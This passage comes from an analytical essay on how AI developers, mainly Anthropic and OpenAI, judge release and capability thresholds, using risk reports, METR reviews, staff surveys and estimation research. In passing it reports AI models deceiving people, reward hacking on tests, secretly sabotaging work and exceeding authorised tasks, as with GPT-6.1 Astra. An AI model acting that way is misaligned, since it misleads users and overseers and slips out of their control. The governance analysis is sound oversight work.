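Karnofsky also points to a wide gap between being unable to show that a risk is low and being able to convince others that it is high. A company could spend years in that gap. A rule that treats any risk the company cannot rule out as dangerous would require it to stop, even though it might have no evidence that would persuade anyone else to stop.

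These are good reasons to expect trouble from automatic consequences, but removing those consequences doesn't remove the commercial pressure to release. The same people can now report a high risk without triggering a pause, which makes it easier to be honest but also easier to release the model anyway.

### Who decides now

Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on December 2. The central document is a Risk Report, which covers the dangers of the company's models, its safeguards, and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. The procedure has four steps:

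1. Anthropic's own specialists assess the risks and write a draft.
2. Other staff, and usually some trusted outsiders, look for weaknesses in it.
3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about deployment and development.
4. They send the decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company.

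This is expert judgment under the definitions used for effort estimates, no matter how many test results go into the draft, because no score or probability determines the two executives' decision.

The board and the trust have to approve the report themselves if "marginal risk" plays a major part in the decision. A developer arguing from marginal risk claims that its model adds little danger because other companies' models are already dangerous. Suppose the yearly chance of some disaster is 1% without AI and 3% with the models already on the market, and a new model would raise it to 3.2%. The new model adds only 0.2 percentage points, but the total is more than three times what it would be without AI. Every developer could make the same argument in turn, so requiring additional approval makes sense.

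Outside review has less influence on the timing of a release. Anthropic is required to get it only when a report covers a model above the threshold for automating AI research and leaves out important information, or when the trust asks for it. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and have 30 days to comment publicly, so the executives may have acted before the reviewers comment. A separate yearly review checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were right.

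Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, not with each release. If it releases a significantly more capable model in between, it has to publish an analysis of that model's risks.

The four revisions since February have changed the definitions and the oversight more than the basic procedure:

| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | April 2 | Redefined the threshold for automated AI research; stated that Anthropic may pause even when the policy does not require it |
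| 3.2 | April 29 | Gave the trust power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | May 26 | Redefined the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | July 8 | Revised the AI research threshold again; required full reports to go to at least 200 employees instead of all regular staff; required disclosure of redactions |

The May revision shows how hard it is to write a threshold that settles a decision by itself. Version 3.0 set the threshold at an AI model that could "significantly help" attackers such as moderately resourced teams with expert support. Under the new definition, the test is whether a model could replace scarce experts, so that a well-funded team would not need to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. This is more specific, and two assessors are more likely to interpret it the same way. But nobody can safely test that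 situation in full, so someone still has to infer the answer from partial evidence.

### Verdicts in words

In February, Anthropic described its new risk reports as documents that "quantify risk" across its deployed models. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) uses words rather than numbers for its main claims about misalignment, which means that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. One claim is that severe, undetected misalignment that affects a model's behaviour in general is "very unlikely". The report supports this claim with four lines of evidence, two suggesting that such misalignment is "unlikely" and two that it is "somewhat unlikely".

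The combined strength of the four pieces of evidence depends on how much they overlap. Suppose "unlikely" means 10% and "somewhat unlikely" means 30%, and that each is the estimate someone starting at 50% would reach from that piece of evidence alone. If the four are independent, together they imply a chance of about 0.2%. If they all depend on the same fact, the chance is still 10% or more. Either could be called "very unlikely" in ordinary speech, so a reader who wants to challenge the conclusion needs to know which is meant.

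A company and an outside reviewer can also agree that risk is low while disagreeing about whether a model has crossed a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

### Did discretion replace commitment?

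Critics of the rewrite objected mostly to the loss of the pause commitment. The blogger thezvi argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions, and that the new policy's basic design principle is flexibility.

Williams and Freund also disliked the change at first. They think it makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, because breaking a public promise would have drawn scrutiny and perhaps the attention of regulators. A pause would also have been a more credible signal that the company took the danger seriously than a report in which it calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies deployment anyway. They worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the added transparency.

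Williams and Freund came to a more positive view after comparing the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the commitment and fallen behind, or kept it and used the exception. Using the exception would have given it a reason to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Williams and Freund had never thought a real pause likely, and they prefer that a company be honest about what it will do. They also value the coverage of models that Anthropic uses only internally, because models can be dangerous before any public release.

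Their remaining complaint is that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to redact. One of their suggestions is to require the board's approval before deploying any model above a certain capability level. People would still make the decision, but they would follow a fixed procedure in the cases where a mistake would matter most. The requirement would also take little work to add, and Anthropic's policy already has a version of it for arguments about marginal risk.

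Anthropic has since added an experimental 14-day waiting period, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. After training each model that "advances the frontier", the company will wait 14 days before using it in research to improve later models. The length of the wait is fixed, but deciding which models advance the frontier takes judgment. At the same time, Anthropic announced a voluntary six-week delay to its next model.

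More rules may follow. *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Anthropic's October roadmap includes a policy on the pace of research. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, proposes laws that would require risk assessments, outside testing and limits on the speed of AI development. Such laws would address the collective action problem better than one company's promise because competitors would have to follow them too.

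### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework gives test scores a larger formal role at the start of the process. OpenAI decides in advance what performance levels indicate that a model may have reached a "High" or "Critical" capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, or AI self-improvement. An internal Safety Advisory Group then reviews the results, can ask for deeper tests, and recommends whether to treat the model as having crossed the threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient.

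The group only advises. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive appoints, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk, while a board committee oversees the process. One clear benefit of separating advisers from the decision-maker is that a written recommendation shows when an executive has overruled the experts. Outsiders learn this only if the company publishes the recommendation or someone leaks it. The framework also allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, which resembles the exception in Anthropic's old policy.

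Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as at OpenAI, a test result can prompt a review but does not decide its outcome. The framework's 2025 versions define "critical capability levels", which describe abilities that could cause severe harm, and set alert thresholds on early-warning tests that are meant to be crossed before a model reaches those levels. If a model reaches a critical level, the developers prepare a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, and an internal governance body decides whether it is good enough.

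That is a sensible use of an imperfect test, because an alarm that goes off too often takes some staff time, while one that automatically blocked a release would create the pressure Karnofsky describes. But once every new model sets off the alarm, the test no longer distinguishes between models, and the decision depends entirely on what the experts do next.

### Fixed scores at xAI and Magic

METR's comparison of company policies found that those of xAI and Magic, a smaller company that makes coding models, rely more on quantitative benchmarks. Under its 2024 policy, Magic would begin a full set of tests for dangerous capabilities once a model scored 50% on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. The rule is easy to check, but the benchmark measures general programming skill, and the score can only be used to decide when to begin those tests.

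In August 2025 xAI set criteria for deploying its models. A model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests, such as requests for help with weapons, and give dishonest answers less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. These criteria come closer than the other companies' rules to basing the release decision on a formal risk model.

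These figures have no clear connection to the amount of harm. If each attempt at a request had an independent 5% chance of getting an answer, someone who tried 20 times would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, since a model may always refuse some requests and always answer others, but the average rate does not show whether this is happening. The average also counts a harmless answer the same as one that removes the last obstacle to an attack. A 5% limit might therefore be very safe for one set of requests and dangerous for another.

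The choice of limit was also a judgment. The MASK benchmark provides no basis for accepting a model that lies 49% of the time but rejecting one that lies 51% of the time. With such a rule, outsiders can see the limit and object to it, and an executive cannot quietly make an exception. However, developers can train a model to do well on the test without making it safer in use.

### The EU code of practice

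The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. A code of practice published in July 2025 sets out how they can meet those duties. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show in another way that it complies with the Act.

The code's chapter on safety and security requires more analysis than most company policies do. For each serious risk, a developer must model how the harm could happen, test its AI model, and estimate the probability and severity of the harm. The estimate can be a probability distribution, a score, a position in a risk matrix or a description in words. A risk model like those built by Murray and colleagues would therefore satisfy this part of the code, and a careful verbal assessment might too.

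Before deciding, the developer must have criteria for which risks it will accept. These must include measurable risk tiers, defined at least partly by what a model can do, with at least one tier that its models have not yet reached. The developer must also allow a safety margin for errors in its tests and for safeguards that may fail. If the risk is not acceptable under these criteria, the developer must not go ahead until it has reduced the risk, and may have to restrict or withdraw the model.

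The code does not specify how much risk is acceptable. Companies choose and apply their own criteria, so two developers could reach opposite decisions about equally dangerous models and both follow the code. Companies must send the EU's AI Office a report that justifies the decision to proceed, including the safety margin, and states the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The report must also describe how the company made the decision and whether outsiders contributed.

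That last requirement may be the most useful. A developer might write, for example, that its argument assumes novices cannot get past a certain laboratory step even with the model's help. If a trial later shows that they can, the developer cannot easily claim that its original judgment allowed for this. The same method would work for a verdict without numbers.

### How outsiders have scored the policies

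SaferAI, the nonprofit behind most of the cyber risk models, published an assessment of twelve companies' frameworks in December 2025. Its researchers based 65 criteria on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each framework on how well it identifies, analyses, treats and governs risk. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A framework that matched the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, so companies could have improved considerably by adopting one another's practices.

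Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, the amount of risk it is willing to accept. A company could, for example, define its tolerance fully by stating that a model should add no more than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an attack that kills a thousand people. The companies instead based their thresholds on what a model can do, and did not state what probability of disaster they would consider too high.

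The assessment graded written policies, which may not reflect how careful a company is in practice. The scores are themselves expert judgments. SaferAI also builds quantitative risk models, so it could be expected to favour policies that call for them. Several of the policies, including Anthropic's, have changed since the assessment.

The low score partly reflects the lack of past AI disasters from which to calculate risk, rather than a reluctance to commit. But a company can state a risk tolerance before it can measure risk accurately. If its executives then call a risk "low", others can at least ask whether they mean 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000, and whether the evidence supports either figure.

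## Release and threshold decisions on record, 2025 and 2026

Anthropic was already finding its thresholds hard to apply in 2025. When it released Claude Opus 4.5, it warned that confidently ruling out the next level of danger was getting harder, partly because the model was nearing or passing the scores meant to rule it out. All but one of the decisions below are Anthropic's, and outsiders have been able to examine much of the reasoning behind them. The exception is OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to shelve a new model, and less is public about it.

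### Claude Opus 4.6 and the survey of sixteen staff

In February 2026 Anthropic had to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 could do the whole job of a remote, entry-level researcher at the company. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model stresses that this is a high bar. A model that could do most of a junior researcher's short tasks would not meet it, because the job also requires reliable work over long periods.

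Anthropic's automated tests for this included tasks such as training a language model and writing a compiler. Anthropic ran them on several versions of Opus 4.6 saved during training and counted the best score any of them achieved. The model roughly reached the scores that Anthropic had set in advance as the limit for a simple "no", so Anthropic could no longer settle the question with these tests.

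The company therefore relied mainly on staff impressions of how the model handled long, complex tasks and on a survey of 16 employees. According to the system card, none of the 16 believed that the model could fully automate an entry-level remote research or engineering job, even with the improved tools expected soon. The Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive, whom the company's policy required to make the decision, concluded that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold.

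Anthropic had already made this verdict less important. After Opus 4.5, it promised to write a detailed report on sabotage, in which a model secretly undermines its own work, for every frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5. Its policy required such a report only for models above the threshold. The promise is sensible because nobody can judge with confidence whether a model is above the threshold, and a mistake no longer determines whether the company writes the report. But Anthropic also used the survey in its February risk report to argue that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low.

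### METR's review of the survey

According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, completed in April 2026, the survey's most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%.

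The result would have looked the same whether all 16 people had privately put the chance at 1% or at 40%. METR recommended adding an option such as "below 1%" or letting people give any percentage.

The wording may also have influenced the answers. The survey's title included the safety level Anthropic hoped to rule out, and staff read in the first lines that their answers would be a main input to that decision. The key question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR thought this phrase might anchor the answers, much like the leading questions in the experiments on software estimators, but classed the problem as minor.

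Five of the 16 employees first gave an answer higher than "unlikely". Anthropic sent them direct messages to ask what they had meant, and reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of the five never directly answered the question, but Anthropic still wrote that no participant believed the model met the threshold. In its original review, METR objected that this counted a missing answer as a "no". An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one did not say.

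Checking whether people understood a question is reasonable, but Anthropic contacted only those whose answers implied a higher risk. If two people had misread the question in each direction, the messages would have corrected the two mistaken high answers and left the two mistaken low ones. METR saw only summaries of the conversations and had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone.

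METR also wanted a larger sample. That would measure the beliefs of Anthropic's staff more precisely, but it would not correct any mistake they all shared. METR doubted the staff's answers partly because programmers in its 2025 trial thought AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down. It was especially sceptical that people who had used a model only briefly could judge the most it might do with better tools.

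Even a correct judgment of whether the model could replace researchers would not have settled how great the risk was. METR pointed out that progress might speed up enormously without the model replacing a researcher, because AI could run all the experiments and analyse the results while people still chose the direction of the research. Anthropic had also assumed that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields, such as research on biological weapons. METR thought this was probably right but wanted to see an argument for it.

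Despite all this, METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. METR would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone. It found the unpublished data Anthropic had shared, including examples of the model's mistakes, useful but not sufficient.

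Anthropic did not yet have evidence from months of public use when it released Opus 4.6, so its conclusion may well have been correct but poorly supported at the time. The lack of reports since then is fairly strong evidence that the model could not do a researcher's whole job. Many people were trying to use it for research, and if it had been able to do the whole job, some of them would have noticed and had good reason to say so.

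METR began its official review on March 6 and gave Anthropic the final versions on April 27, about eleven weeks after the model's release. By then Anthropic had announced a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but did not use it, and it removed nothing from the text. METR still said it wanted future agreements to allow only the removal of sensitive information.

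### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of a leap in the model's ability to hack, and let them use it to secure their own software. Epoch AI (2026), in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws. It was less clear how much better the model was at finding them in practice.

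Anthropic also had to judge whether the model had crossed the threshold for automated research, which the company had redefined a few days earlier. According to the online summary *Autonomy Threat Models*, a model would now cross the threshold if it could replace a whole set of research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI dramatically accelerated progress, for example by doubling its pace.

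Anthropic concluded in Mythos Preview's system card that the model had done neither, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. It acknowledged that this judgment was hard to explain in a way others could follow and check. The system card includes results from research tasks and a note on reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. This can make a model look more capable than it is, so the test scores also needed interpretation.

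Part of the difficulty was that staff surveys suggested the model made employees about four times as productive. That may sound like more than enough to double the pace of progress, but a fourfold gain in productivity does not make progress four times as fast. A simple calculation by Cotra, who works at METR, helps to explain the gap. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra divides progress in AI into two parts, more computing power for training and better algorithms. If AI speeds up only the work on algorithms, the overall pace is:

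Overall pace = (1 − s) + s × m

Here s is the share of normal progress that comes from algorithms, and m is how many times faster algorithms are improving. To double the overall pace, m has to be 3 if s is one-half and 2.5 if s is two-thirds.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and computing power for experiments are equally important, then in a standard economic model the pace of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour. Making researchers four times as productive therefore doubles that pace. Overall progress becomes 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast, which is a large acceleration but still below the threshold. Doubling overall progress would require making researchers about six to nine times as productive.

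These assumptions are rough, and the calculation also requires the survey's "four times" to be accurate. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, doubted that it was. Its *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests, as one interpretation of Anthropic's reasoning, that progress might double when the survey figure reached forty times. On Cotra's assumptions, the survey would then have to overstate the real gain by a factor of roughly four to six. This is possible, since people often misjudge how much AI helps them, but it would make the survey a poor basis for the decision.

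Redwood Research called the public evidence on how much Mythos Preview accelerated AI research "extremely limited". It asked Anthropic either to publish the calculation linking productivity to progress or to let outsiders review it privately. This seems a modest request even when a judgment is hard to explain, because a company can still write down its best estimate of the productivity gain, how much it discounts the survey, and what share of progress it attributes to algorithms, which would let critics dispute specific numbers.

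### The August 2026 risk report

By August the main question was how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research as a whole. Cotra summarises the threshold in the policy that took effect in July as two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and the acceleration must plausibly come from AI automating research rather than from more computing power or other inputs.

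In its August risk report, Anthropic judged that it was below the threshold, but it was less confident of this than before, according to the technology news site SiliconANGLE. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. It also reports that Anthropic had no plan to release Model 2, an internal system that appeared to be stronger than the company's best public model.

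According to the published report, AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR was allowed to read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR used numbers from the private version to calculate a figure of 1.97 for one leading indicator.

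Nobody can measure the pace of research accurately enough to tell 1.97 from 2. The public statement was true of the central estimate, but it would have been equally true of an estimate of 1.3, and readers could not tell which was closer. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The threshold probably encouraged the less informative wording, because it focused attention on whether the pace had reached a set level rather than on how fast it was.

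In its November 5 review of this part of the risk report, METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk but thought they might already have crossed the threshold. The two views are compatible because the threshold is meant as an early warning, so a model can cross it while the risk is still low. When that happens, the developer mainly needs to know that the model has crossed it.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust also had the power to request an outside review of the August report. It had not done so, according to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*. METR reviewed the section on automated research as part of a separate investigation.

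### METR's estimate of a twofold acceleration

That investigation gave METR much more access than outsiders usually get. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October. The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR accepted no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of AI models, mostly to analyse the data.

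METR's main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Including models from every developer lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR said the difference could be because Anthropic's earlier figures were understated or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

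Overall, METR judged that the true figure was about 2, and said it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected several earlier estimates in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), where RSI stands for recursive self-improvement. They include a forecast for 2026 by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt and a figure from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published in late September.

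| Estimate | Pace of progress compared with before |
|---|---|
| Greenblatt's forecast for 2026 | 1.15 to 1.3 times |
| Anthropic's public risk report, August | Less than 2 times |
| METR's calculation from the private version | 1.97 times |
| System card for Claude Opus 5.5, September | At least 1.5 times |
| METR, from the index for Anthropic's models | 1.9 times |
| METR, from the index for all developers' models | 1.4 times |
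| METR's overall judgment, November | About 2 times |

Even an exact measurement of 1.9 would not show whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. The policy compares today's pace with the pace before AI contributed much, but METR's baseline runs to October 2025, when AI was already helping to some extent. If that help had raised the baseline pace by 10%, an acceleration of 1.9 would be 2.09 relative to the earlier pace.

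The condition about causes could have the opposite effect. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, or 0.72 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.72 times its earlier level. This could be read strictly, as AI not yet having doubled the pace, or more generously, as progress having roughly doubled with AI plausibly the main reason. Someone has to choose between these readings by judgment, because more data would not settle which one to use.

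Outsiders could not have made this estimate from public information. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at released models could argue that Anthropic had made a single jump with Mythos Preview and then returned to its old pace. The scores of its unreleased models rule that out. But METR neither requested nor received access to those models, so it relied on Anthropic's records of their performance.

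Anthropic's redactions cover most of the key evidence. METR quotes the company's explanation that they were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a legitimate concern for safety as well as for business, since publishing information that speeds up AI development could increase the danger. METR listed the important kinds of evidence that it could and could not discuss, and said that much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in several ways.

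Cotra says the redactions cover METR's reasons for thinking that AI caused most of the acceleration, and Mowshowitz says they cover its analysis of what might slow progress down. Readers can therefore examine the index but have to trust METR on the cause and on what is likely to happen next. There is some reason to trust METR, since its team had not expected a large acceleration, so it is less likely to have simply found what it was looking for.

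Cotra, who did not work on the assessment or see the redacted parts, thinks the public version shows that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra adds that faster progress uses up the easiest improvements sooner, so researchers need increasing help to maintain the same pace. Allowing for this raises the required productivity gain to about tenfold, and Anthropic's staff were informally reporting a gain of about twelvefold. The two figures are close, but this is weak evidence because Cotra considers substantially higher or lower values plausible and the staff's figure has the same weaknesses as earlier self-reports.

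### A threshold met on expectation

Anthropic's public position changed quickly in November, while it prepared to sell shares to the public. In a securities filing on November 2, it wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Yang (2026) reported on the Chinese news site DoNews that the company had not yet found that any current model was above the threshold and was still evaluating the data. Anthropic also said it had no plans to let Claude design and build later frontier models without substantial human oversight, even if that became technically possible.

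A week later, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, Anthropic judged that the model had not met the threshold but called this assessment uncertain. On November 10 it filed a further amendment saying that the company had met the threshold, because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, since the first is about a single model and the second about where Anthropic's research is heading.

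Counting expectations toward a threshold is sensible when a danger can grow quickly. If a company waits until it has measured a doubling, it will already have spent months working at the faster pace, and the next model may arrive before the measurement is finished. But an expectation is harder to check than a score. Honest experts can expect different things from the same graph, and a company that wanted to avoid crossing the threshold could claim to expect a slowdown.

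Whether a verdict is about a model or about the company could also affect how much outside scrutiny it gets. Anthropic's policy requires outside review of a risk report if it covers a model above this threshold and leaves out important information. A finding that the company as a whole expects to double its pace does not clearly trigger that rule, so it might get less outside scrutiny than the same finding about one model.

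Commercial pressure may have pushed both for and against finding that the threshold had been met. In August, such a finding would have raised awkward questions about safety, but in a document for investors, faster research is also a selling point. Yang notes that the filing supports Anthropic's claims about its technical lead and also includes a warning to investors that new safety limits could affect its business. Nothing public shows that either motive changed the verdict, and METR had independently reached a similar view five days earlier. But because the incentives differ, a company's errors may not always understate the danger.

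### OpenAI and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in September. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, explained that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

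Tests can measure how often a model deceives people in a fixed set of situations, but people have to decide what rate is acceptable. Suppose deception rises from 10 cases in 1,000 test runs to 20. At the same rates in ordinary use, a million tasks would include 10,000 more deceptions. Most might be trivial, such as falsely claiming to have double-checked a sum, while a few might hide a serious failure from someone who relied on the result. OpenAI's staff had to decide how much weight to give each kind, and whether the behaviour in the tests was likely to occur in real use.

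A company that followed only the capability thresholds in OpenAI's 2025 framework could have released GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model's reported problem was its behavior rather than its capabilities.

OpenAI deserves credit for delaying a product that was nearly ready. A decision to hold back a model is also more convincing than a decision to release one, because it costs the company money. But a model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is a bad product as well as a safety risk, so OpenAI had both commercial and safety reasons for the delay. The case therefore doesn't show whether OpenAI would hold back a dangerous model that customers wanted.

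It also does not answer the objection that no company should make such decisions alone. OpenAI wrote the standard, ran the tests, judged the results and chose what to tell the public. People who might be harmed by a bad release had no say. Outsiders also cannot tell from the shelving how far GPT-6.1 Astra fell below the standard, or by how much GPT-6.2 Astra exceeded it.

The company could argue that its own staff know the model best, and that is often true. METR needed eleven weeks inside Anthropic to form a view, and an outside body with a veto could delay a safe model for months or approve a dangerous one by mistake. But outsiders can be useful without a veto. A developer could show its evidence to an independent group before release, and the group could publish a short verdict even if it had to keep the details secret. METR's work at Anthropic suggests that companies can share this much,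 though both of METR's reviews came out long after the decisions they examined, when they could correct the record but no longer change what was decided.

Withholding a model from the public does not remove every risk, because staff can still use it. Anthropic implicitly recognised this by including Model 2 in its August risk report. If a model deceives people or exceeds its instructions, a mistake may matter most in internal use, because the model could be working on the company's next model.

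### Judging the decisions without a comparison group

These cases cannot show whether judgment leads to better decisions than a formal rule. No company has made the same decision both ways, and outsiders mostly hear about cases that companies choose to disclose.

In at least two of the cases, a strict rule would have led to a different conclusion from the one Anthropic reached. A rule that counted every model reaching Anthropic's preset test scores as over the threshold would have put Opus 4.6 over it in February. METR's later evidence suggests that this would have been a false alarm. In November, a rule requiring a measured acceleration of at least 2 on the index would have put Anthropic below the threshold, at 1.9, whereas its experts put it above. Judgment was more permissive than the rule in February and stricter in November. Two cases are far too few to show whether judgment or the rules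 were more accurate, and the result in each depends on how the rule is written.

The absence of a catastrophe after these releases is also weak evidence that the decisions were careful. Suppose a careless company's releases lead to disaster 2% of the time and a careful company's 0.5% of the time. The careless company would still have an 82% chance of making ten releases without a disaster, compared with 95% for the careful one. Starting from even odds, it would take about 150 releases without a disaster to make it ten times as likely that a company was careful as that it was careless. No developer has released that many frontier models, and the models change so much that early releases would reveal little about later ones.

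Smaller predictions can be checked much sooner. In its survey, Anthropic asked whether Opus 4.6 could replace a researcher within three months, so by May 2026 it could have checked the answers. Someone who had said 2% would have deserved more credit than someone who had said 45%, but the form recorded both as "below 50%", so Anthropic could not learn from the answers which of its 16 experts to trust next time.

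## Whether findings on effort estimates apply to catastrophic risk

No AI catastrophe has happened, so nobody can test whether experts or formal models predict such events more accurately. Studies of software effort estimates are a substitute, and their value to an AI developer depends on how similar estimating effort is to estimating catastrophic risk.

### Similarities

The link between a software project's size and the effort it takes shifts as technology changes, and the link between an AI model's abilities and the harm it causes may be even less stable. Jackson and colleagues point out that most current risk models describe one likely attack on defenders who never react. Real defenders respond during an attack, and both sides change their methods from month to month.

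Software companies and AI developers both have little data of their own to fit a model to. A software company may have a few dozen finished projects, while an AI developer has a handful of major releases. Models that had not been fitted to a software company's own data usually estimated effort less accurately than experts did, which is a reason to favour expert judgment about AI risk too.

Staff who have worked with a new AI model for weeks also have contextual information about it, much as a project leader does about the programmers. But they lack some of the information they need. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) notes that companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have intelligence about possible attackers and society's weak points.

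People in both fields are under pressure to be optimistic, because clients want low estimates and AI companies want to launch on time. Jørgensen suggested, on weak evidence, that models help most where experts are likely to be very overoptimistic. Even a perfect analogy would therefore not settle whether to rely on experts or models, since unstable relationships, scarce data and contextual information favour experts, while pressure to be optimistic favours models.

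### Differences

A software estimator usually learns within a year or so how long a project took, but someone who puts the risk from a release at 1 in 10,000 will probably never find out whether that was right. Experts therefore lack the feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary for reliable intuition, but formal models also lack outcomes to calibrate them. In software, the most accurate manager had run similar projects and several of the best models used the company's own records, but no such experience or records exist for catastrophes.

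The incentives are also worse. A software company that underestimates a project often pays for part of the overrun. An AI developer earns the revenue from a release, while most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people. The experts who judge the risk also usually work for the developer. Software companies bidding for contracts have a similar incentive to underestimate, but the client finds out when the project runs over.

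Findings about how people make estimates probably apply to AI better than the ten-to-six score does. Psychologists have found anchoring and overconfidence in many fields, and there is no obvious reason why AI experts would be immune. The score came from particular managers and formulas, so it may not hold for AI experts and risk models. The software research is therefore more useful for deciding how to question experts than for deciding whether to trust them over a risk model.

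### Why average accuracy is the wrong measure

The harm from different errors is also far more unequal than in effort estimation. Suppose a catastrophe would do 10,000 times as much harm as delaying a release, and the developer would use the delay to remove the risk. If the probability of catastrophe is p, the expected harm from releasing the model now is 10,000 × p times the harm from delaying it. Release is justified only if 10,000 × p is less than 1, so p has to be below 1 in 10,000.

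Suppose two experts assess 20 AI models. Nineteen of the models have a risk of 1 in 100,000, and one has a risk of 1 in 1,000. The first expert puts all 20 at 1 in 100,000. The second recognises the dangerous model but puts each of the others at 1 in 50,000, twice the true risk. The developer releases every model whose estimated risk is below 1 in 10,000.

| | Expert who misses the dangerous model | Expert who doubles the other risks |
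|---|---|---|
| Average error (MAPE) | 5% | 95% |
| Models released | 20 | 19 |
| Expected cost, in delays | 11.9 | 2.9 |

The expert with the much smaller average error causes about four times as much expected loss as the other expert. Doubling a tiny risk counts as a 100% error but does no harm, because the estimate stays below the limit. Underestimating a risk a hundredfold counts as an error of only 99%.

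Most of the software studies measured average accuracy, so they could have ranked these two experts in the wrong order. The Dutch survey that counted extreme overruns used a more relevant measure, but it included too few very large projects to be conclusive.

### When the estimates fall on both sides of the limit

Suppose estimates of the probability that a release causes a catastrophe range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, and that a catastrophe would be 10,000 times as harmful as delaying the release. The expected harm from releasing is then between one tenth and ten times the harm from delaying, so the range alone is not enough to decide whether to release.

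A formal rule such as "release if the risk is below 1 in 10,000" needs a single figure to compare with the limit. For a range of 0.1 to 10 in 10,000, the midpoint on a logarithmic scale is exactly 1 in 10,000, and the ordinary average of the two ends is about 5 in 10,000. A cautious rule would use the upper end. Whoever writes the rule has to choose between these figures beforehand, and that choice could decide whether the model is released. If both ends are equally likely to be right, the ordinary average gives the correct expected harm from release, equal to that of about five delays, so the developer should wait.

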